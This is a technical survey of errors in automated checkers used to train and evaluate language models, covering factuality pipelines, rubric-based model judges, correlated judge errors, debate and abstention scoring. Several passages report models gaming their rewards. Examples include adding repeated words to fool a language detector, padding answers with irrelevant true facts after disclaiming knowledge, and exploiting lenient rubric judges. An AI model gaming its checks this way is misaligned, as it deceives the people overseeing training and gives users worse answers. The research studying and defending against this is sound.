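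*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted answer right in one and some wrong in the other. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so it would run identically in both and leave the same record. A monitor with no other information about correctness couldn't tell the worlds apart, even with more verdicts from the same checker.

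Extra information has to come from outside the checker, for example from people who audit some of the answers it accepts. Moya and colleagues use such audits to adjust each training step so that it discourages wrong answers that the checker accepted and favours right answers. In their language-model experiment, accuracy had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall.

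Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step prevented most of the damage in runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty checker, but combined it with correct reasoning.

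### Correcting for known error rates

If the checker errs at random and at known rates, the trainer can correct the reward. As before, let t be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f its false positive rate. A right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so the corrected reward

(r − f) / (t − f)

averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an accepted answer earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125.

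GRPO already subtracts the group's average, so f drops out of the numerator, and the correction mainly makes up for a weakened signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that for a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the corrected training step equals, on average, the step a perfect checker would give. For ordinary GRPO, the match is approximate. In the results Gupta and Joshi collected, this method raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points, using error rates estimated from labelled examples. A related method added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

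Neither method can raise the 51% in the worked example, because all accepted answers get the same corrected reward. Training therefore still multiplies the right and wrong ones by the same factor. The same limit appeared in experiments, where the related correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

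### The cost of rejecting right answers

False negatives withhold reward from right answers without rewarding wrong ones. If the checker in the worked example were sound, accuracy at the optimum would be 89% with every right answer accepted, and 80% with a particular half of them always rejected. In the second case, the model would shift towards the right answers that pass.

Egashira and colleagues trained models against a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual, but with a delay. OLMo3-7B kept answering in English but added repeated words that caused language-detection errors. A model can't adapt in this way if the checker rejects every answer on a topic, because it learns nothing from groups of answers that all fail.

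Wrong rejections are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of the 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based mathematics checker were correct. The usual causes were differences in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) proposes using a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers, which takes less compute than having a large model judge every answer. This raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step.

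The second opinion can introduce wrong acceptances, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. False positives do more damage than false negatives. In one of the experiments with random errors, two conditions had the same gap of 0.3 between t and f. Training reached 16.0% accuracy when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% under clean rewards. The difference is likely to be larger when a model can learn to trigger the false positives.

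## Checking factual claims against retrieved documents

A chess engine can test claims about a position, and a solver can test claims against formalised rules, but no program contains the facts behind most biographies, travel guides or medical overviews. Software can check these texts by searching for documents and asking a language model whether they support each claim. This gives a fair estimate of the share of claims that are supported, but the verdicts on individual claims are less reliable. Models trained to raise that share have learned to say less or to pad their answers with irrelevant facts.

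### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a model writes a biography of Albert Einstein that includes the sentence "He was born in Ulm and won the Nobel Prize in 1922 for the theory of relativity." A typical checker handles it in five steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into single claims: he was born in Ulm, he won the Nobel Prize in 1922, and he won it for the theory of relativity.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with "Albert Einstein".
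3. The software searches an encyclopedia or the web for each claim and collects relevant passages.
4. A language model reads the passages and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
5. The software divides the number of supported claims by the total.

The passages should support the birthplace but not the reason for the prize, which was Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect. The date is harder to check because Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922. The sentence scores 2/3 if the checker interprets "in 1922" as the date of the award, and 1/3 if it interprets it as the year of the prize. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim to show how a search can mislead a checker, since the retrieved pages may mention both years.

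The method became standard with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The group had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. Splitting sentences into claims mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written them. Checking one biography this way cost $4, so the group also built an automatic checker.

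For each of the three systems, at least one version of the automatic checker came within two points of the human score. A close score is little evidence that individual verdicts are correct, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Labelling claims at random would have given a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT, even though half the labels would have been wrong.

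In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which searches Google instead of Wikipedia. A language model rewrites each claim, checks that it is relevant, writes up to five search queries and then gives a verdict. One claim can take up to 13 calls to the model and the search engine combined.

A share of supported claims measures only precision, so a very short text can score 100%. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision with a measure of how much the text covers. If S of a text's T claims have support and a good answer should contain K supported claims, then

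P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

With K = 20, a text with five claims, all supported, scores 0.40, while a text with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 0.80. However, the evaluator has to choose K, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing it could move the score of the same texts by more than 0.1.

### Newer checkers

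Later systems mostly tried to extract better claims or to search less. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, using the surrounding sentences as context. Earlier methods could take more than 100 seconds per text, so VeriFastScore (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence first and then uses one trained model to extract and judge all the claims together. EAVer (Zheng and colleagues) groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when its confidence is low, and keeps notes on what it finds for checking later claims.

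Zheng and colleagues tested these systems on a benchmark of about 7,000 human-labelled claims. The table gives each system's false positive rate, along with its average number of searches per text over this benchmark and a second one.

| System | False positive rate | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
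| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 36% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 0 |

The older pipelines ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so they might do better with a current one. Even the best systems in this test accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

SAFE made the opposite mistake on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested it on research reports that AI agents had compiled from many sources. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, and its overall accuracy was 56%. It relies on short search-engine snippets, while the evidence for a technical claim is often spread over a whole paper. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the documents and uses follow-up questions to check details. Its accuracy was 83% with the same underlying model, at a cost of $1.16 per claim, and 87% with GPT-5. Checking ten related claims together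 cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

### Using the score as a reward

Developers can also use such a score to train a model, as they do with unit tests. The simplest reward is the share of claims that are supported. If a model writes a biography with 30 claims, 9 of them supported, it scores 0.30. If it instead writes one sentence that it is sure of, it scores 1.00, even though the reader gets eight fewer supported claims.

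*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with three parts. For a text with F supported claims out of T, it is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [better than the reference answer].

The first part is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, so a text with one claim, correctly supported, scores 0.5, and a text with nine out of nine supported scores 0.9. The second part rewards detail, with a logarithm that makes each additional claim add less than the one before. The third part is 1 if a language model rates the text higher than the original model's answer and 0 otherwise.

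The third part was added to stop another way of gaming the score. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version answered that he was an immigration attorney, stated that it had little information about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how different combinations of the parts affected a model with eight billion parameters, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a stronger model rated the trained model's answers above those of the untrained model.

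| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per text | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail, but not preference, produced texts that were the most precise but the least helpful. Different implementations of VeriScore provided the training reward and the final score, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

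Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give the whole text a single reward. A language model compares the text with retrieved documents, and the reward is 0 if any part contradicts them and 1 otherwise. Padding the text with safe claims therefore doesn't offset errors. If 8 of 10 claims are right, adding ten true ones raises the share of correct claims from 80% to 90%, but the text still earns 0 because the two errors remain.

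This reward also favours short texts. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a text with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limited this effect. When the penalty was weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, an eight-billion-parameter model cut its claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Its score on a general test of chatbot answers stayed at about 54%, whereas training on VeriScore lowered it to 42%.

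A third approach specifies what each answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote a list of key points for every question. Rewarding only the absence of unsupported sentences raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41%, but the score for covering the key points fell from 0.46 to 0.33. Rewarding only coverage raised that score to 0.55 but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 10%. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and preference improved both measures modestly, to 27% and 0.50.

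Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality. On common tests, none clearly beat the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one artefact. The small gain came from the method with the three-part reward, which they had trained for only about a tenth of the original steps, so their result does not refute the earlier one. The artefact came from a model trained on short answers, which had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies averaged only three words.

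The group also found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers, regardless of the method used. In a run without the preference part, a model asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for precision.

### Support and truth

A source can support a claim that is false, so Min and colleagues defined their score relative to a chosen source and assumed that the source does not contradict itself. They found an exception in a Wikipedia article, which said a film had won its maker several awards, although a table listed only one and the cited news article did not support the claim. Huang and colleagues note that the source cited in a research report may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so they check claims against the wider literature.

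None of the pipeline's five steps establishes when a page was last correct or who wrote it. An old page can support a claim that someone runs a company long after that person has left. The checker may also accept a false claim because it finds the same claim on a website, in text generated by a language model.

Other claims are true, but the search can't find a source for them, so the checker labels them the same way as false ones. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about twenty points, a larger change than any training method had produced, and the ranking of the methods changed too. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

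Even when a source exists, the checker may miss it or read it too strictly. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, analyzes 150 errors. In 54, the search had not found the supporting passage. In 83, the checker had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not repeat some detail, such as an exact count. The other 13 were unreadable outputs.

### Errors in splitting and judging

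Language models usually split texts into claims faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one claim misstated its text, and 13 made no sense without their context. But there are many faithful ways to split a text. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same texts, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. This variation adds noise to every score.

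Splitting can also remove the part of a sentence that is false. "The minister resigned after the scandal broke" might be split into "The minister resigned" and "The scandal broke", which can both be true even if the minister resigned first. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly objects that a flat list of facts cannot represent their order or grouping. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps more context by checking simple sentences whole. It checks a sentence's parts separately only when the links between the people and things mentioned are long or broken, and even then the checking model sees the full sentence.

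Estimates of how often the judging model is wrong vary widely. Two researchers working with Amatya labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both gave the same label, it matched VeriScore's verdict for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 50% false positive rate in the earlier table. One likely reason is that the researchers judged whether the retrieved evidence settled each claim, which tests the verdict but not the search. The texts and underlying models also differed.

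A second checker helps to identify doubtful verdicts but not to correct them. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired each of three language models with a smaller model trained to recognise whether one text implies another. When the two agreed on a scientific claim, they were right 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the language model. When they disagreed, the language model was still right in about three quarters of cases. Changing every disputed verdict to "not enough evidence" therefore made the results worse. With the best language model, this change corrected 11 wrong verdicts but made 133 right ones wrong.

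Some of the measured errors are mistakes in the human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reviewed 344 suspicious cases from standard benchmarks and found that 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong label, and 68 were errors by the model. Research reports are even harder for people to check. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check reports on their own subjects, and hid claims with known labels among the rest. The specialists labelled only 61% of these hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 91% after three more rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers. They sometimes accepted a checker's wrong verdict, but much more often they used its evidence to correct their own mistakes.

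## Model judges and rubrics where no program can check

Developers use a second model as a judge when they test or train for qualities that can't be checked against a database or web page, such as whether advice is sound, an explanation is clear or a story is well written. Increasingly, they also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A rubric makes scores easier to trace and improves small judge models most. But a model trained to score well on a rubric can learn to satisfy the listed criteria while its answers get worse overall. Adding judges often helps less than expected, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

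### From a single score to a list of criteria

A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, r, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time. The score comes without an explanation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

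A language model can instead act as a judge and write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. People can read the reasoning, but it may not make the verdict more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three such judges with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. Each decision model was compared with each language model on nine sets of texts that people had graded, and was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

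Rubrics change the question the judge has to answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, where the judge gives one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, where the judge grades dimensions such as accuracy and style separately. Atomic rubrics are the most fine-grained and reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

Suppose a beginner asks the invented chess program why White's position is uncomfortable and what to do about it. The table gives a possible atomic rubric for the answer, using the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria.

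| Criterion | Weight | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Says that Black threatens mate in two | Essential, 1.0 | A model finds the claim, an engine confirms it |
| Recommends a move that stops the mate | Essential, 1.0 | A model finds the move, an engine tests it |
| Explains which white pieces stand badly and why | Important, 0.7 | Judge |
| Explains every technical term it uses | Important, 0.7 | Judge |
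| Avoids suggesting that the extra knight makes White safe | Pitfall, 0.9 | Judge |
| Uses at most 120 words | Optional, 0.3 | A program counts |

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, 4.6. An answer that meets every criterion except the third scores 3.9/4.6, or 0.85.

The rubric replaces one vague question with six narrower ones, three of which a program can largely check. None of the six covers whether the rest of the answer is true or whether a beginner would understand it, so an answer that meets all six criteria and also falsely claims that Black's queen is trapped scores 1.00. The weights can also make the score misleading, since an answer whose recommended move allows the mate still scores 0.78 if it meets the other five criteria.

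### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for reinforcement learning instead of the usual answer keys and unit tests. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. OpenAI models turned each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and training with GRPO made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

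In the most successful version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one grade, which replaced the sum of the weights. A model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain grades from 1 to 10 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 7% higher. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

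A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, which allowed a comparison with the doctors' own rubrics.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain grade | 23.9% |
| Plain grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
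| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric added 7.8 points. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Expert knowledge mattered more than whether a doctor or a model wrote the criteria.

GPT-4o-mini judged the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that this judge wrongly accepts. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but does not have this problem, because that test compares answers with a key.

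### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, examines that possibility. It distinguishes two ways a model can earn reward it does not deserve. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer fails, or the rubric may omit something that matters, so that even a perfect judge would reward bad answers.

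The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B as the judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

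To measure gaming of the judge, the group looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

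The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In the chess rubric, for example, an answer might name the badly placed pieces but not say why they are badly placed. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea as the required one, as if "White's king is in danger" were the same as "Black threatens mate in two".

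A panel of three leading models is expensive, so the group also devised a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the trained model's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured the average log-probability per token that the model gave these answers with and without the rubric. The difference, called the *self-internalization gap*, shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each training run, it followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the training reward rose almost to the end, but the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. It cannot reveal what a rubric omits, because it only compares the model with its own rubric-guided answers.

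To find such omissions, the group had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain the panel's preference for the shorter original answers.

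The probable cause is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and answers met 27.6% of them before training and 42.5% after. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%, and answers met 51.6% of them before training and 49.6% after. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The group did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, which would directly test this explanation.

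### Repairing the rubric

To rely less on the judge, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, send each criterion to a program where possible and to a language model otherwise. For the chess rubric, a model would extract the recommended move, and a program would compare it with the correct moves. The model would not see the correct moves, so it could not copy one of them. The extracted item must be a value, such as a move or a time. If the model could return "true" when an answer fits a complicated description, the program would only be repeating the model's judgment.

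Yu and colleagues also give an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion, so that minor merits can't make up for serious faults. The chess answer that allowed mate would score 0 instead of 0.78. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, their method beat ordinary training with verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, depending on the training data. Most of those questions have definite answers, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would help with advice or prose.

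*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during training, before the model has learned to exploit it. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion with half of the total weight, and the earlier criteria share the rest. With a fixed rubric, a four-billion-parameter model's win rate against the original model levelled off at 55% to 65%. With the changing rubric, it reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, but human readers also preferred stories from the model trained with the changing rubric 70.5% of the time. On a second writing benchmark, models trained with the fixed and changing rubrics scored almost the same, 80.3 and 80.9. The method also combines pairwise comparison with changing criteria, so comparing it with the fixed rubric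 does not isolate the effect of either one.

Experts can also supply the criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) of the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that a model judge using these criteria agreed with expert grades it had not seen. They then combined the judge's score with a computed measure of the search results. The model found the right passage among the first three results up to 6% more often than models trained with an all-or-nothing reward. Much of the gain may come from the combined reward's finer scale. Scores differed within 44% of the groups of sampled rewrites, compared with 6.5% under the all-or-nothing reward, and the trainer learns from these differences.

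### Combining weak checkers

Several unreliable judges could in principle do the work of one reliable judge. In the earlier example, a model that is right 5% of the time and a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones gave a precision of 51%. Suppose the software now releases an answer only if two such checkers accept it. If their errors are independent, both accept a given wrong answer with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and precision becomes

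0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025) ≈ 95%.

If both checkers accept exactly the same wrong answers, the second one changes nothing and precision stays at 51%.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe Weaver, which combines many judges and reward models and gives the more accurate ones more influence. Measuring their accuracy directly would take many labelled answers, so Weaver infers it from how often they agree. In the earlier notation, with accuracy p and acceptance rates t for right answers and f for wrong ones, independent errors in checkers 1 and 2 would give

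share that both accept = p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂.

The software can count the left-hand side without labels showing which answers are right, and it estimates p from a handful of labelled questions. Each pair of checkers adds more equations of this kind, and with enough pairs Weaver can estimate every t and f, then calculate how likely each answer is to be right. But if two checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and Weaver may overestimate their reliability.

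In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and Weaver used 33 checkers to select one. The model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time, its most common answer 72.2%, and Weaver's choice 87.7%. A plain average of ten leading reward models reached only 69.1%, while a perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. Adding more checkers brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

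### How often judges share their errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

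k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel outright.

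Weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when the weights were based on the right answers. Weaver probably gained more from weighting because its checkers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, so it helped to know which ones to trust, whereas Kohli's nine judges all had error rates between 28% and 36% on the main task.

Other studies find the same overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025)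 found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Using a different kind of judge does not necessarily help. When the decision model Jev was wrong with high confidence, the language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. If the second checker in the worked example also accepted 96% of the outputs that the first wrongly accepted, precision would rise only from 51% to 52%.

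### Models that check their own answers

The overlap should be greatest when a model checks its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the checker's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which is the most that resampling with that checker could add to accuracy. This gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families.

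Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a separate self-check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families. In the Weaver experiments, using self-checks to choose among 100 answers gave a correct one 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than taking the first answer.

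Models differ in how well they check their own answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), leading models checked solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B's self-checks separated right from wrong answers better than the average probability of the answer's tokens did, but a DeepSeek model of similar size checked its own answers poorly.

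A model checks its own work better when a program does part of the checking. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model became worse at checking sums as the number of terms grew, and that letting it write and run code removed most of the decline. With this help, the small model chose among 64 of its own solutions and outscored an eight-billion-parameter model's single attempt on competition mathematics.

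Models also seem better at comparing two of their own outputs than at certifying one. When Motwani and colleagues had a model pick the best of several stories it had written, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to ones the model had not selected, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. This ability let them use a copy of the original model as the judge in their training method.

### Debate and prover-verifier games

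Designers can make the judge's task easier instead of improving the judge. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue before a weaker judge. A judge that could not find a mistake alone may still recognise it when one of the debaters points it out. The method assumes that an honest debater can expose a false argument in terms the judge can follow. This assumption fails when an argument is long and nobody can locate its flaw.

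Many earlier experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying quotations. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic. Debate improved the judge's score, which weights right and wrong answers equally, by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points under a simpler prompt.

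In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as before. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish that these two conditions explain the success, though the hypothesis is plausible. The group has not tested it on advice or prose, where nobody can compute the right verdict.

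The judge's ability matters in other experiments too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for model judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the debaters work together to settle their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered it by about 3% for stronger ones, which may be better able to learn from the conflict.

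A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The method assumes that solutions can be made easy to check without making false ones equally convincing. Training one model to be both right and easy to check can also make it less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. To avoid this, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the solver fixed and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The translations were easier to follow and did not reduce the system's accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers on a large scale.

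## Abstaining and giving statistical guarantees

When no checker can tell whether a particular answer is right, a system can still limit how often it is wrong by declining to answer or by deleting the claims with the lowest confidence scores. The results depend heavily on how good those scores are. With a set of labelled examples, a designer can turn even mediocre scores into a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee holds on average over many questions and may require deleting much of the answer.

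### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability q, giving it earns on average

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − c(1 − q). This is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c), so a model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore gains 0.6 points on average when c = 1 and 0.2 when c = 3, but loses 1 point on average when c = 9.

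Conversely, a user who wants a threshold t can set the penalty to t/(1 − t). If the model's confidence is accurate and it follows the rule, at least a fraction t of its answers will be right. The fraction will usually be higher, since the model's confidence in most answers will be above t.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The birthday result described at the start explains why a model makes false statements after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of these statements through later training to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, which amounts to setting c to zero. A model therefore has a better chance of earning a point by guessing than by answering "I don't know."

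Suppose two models both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

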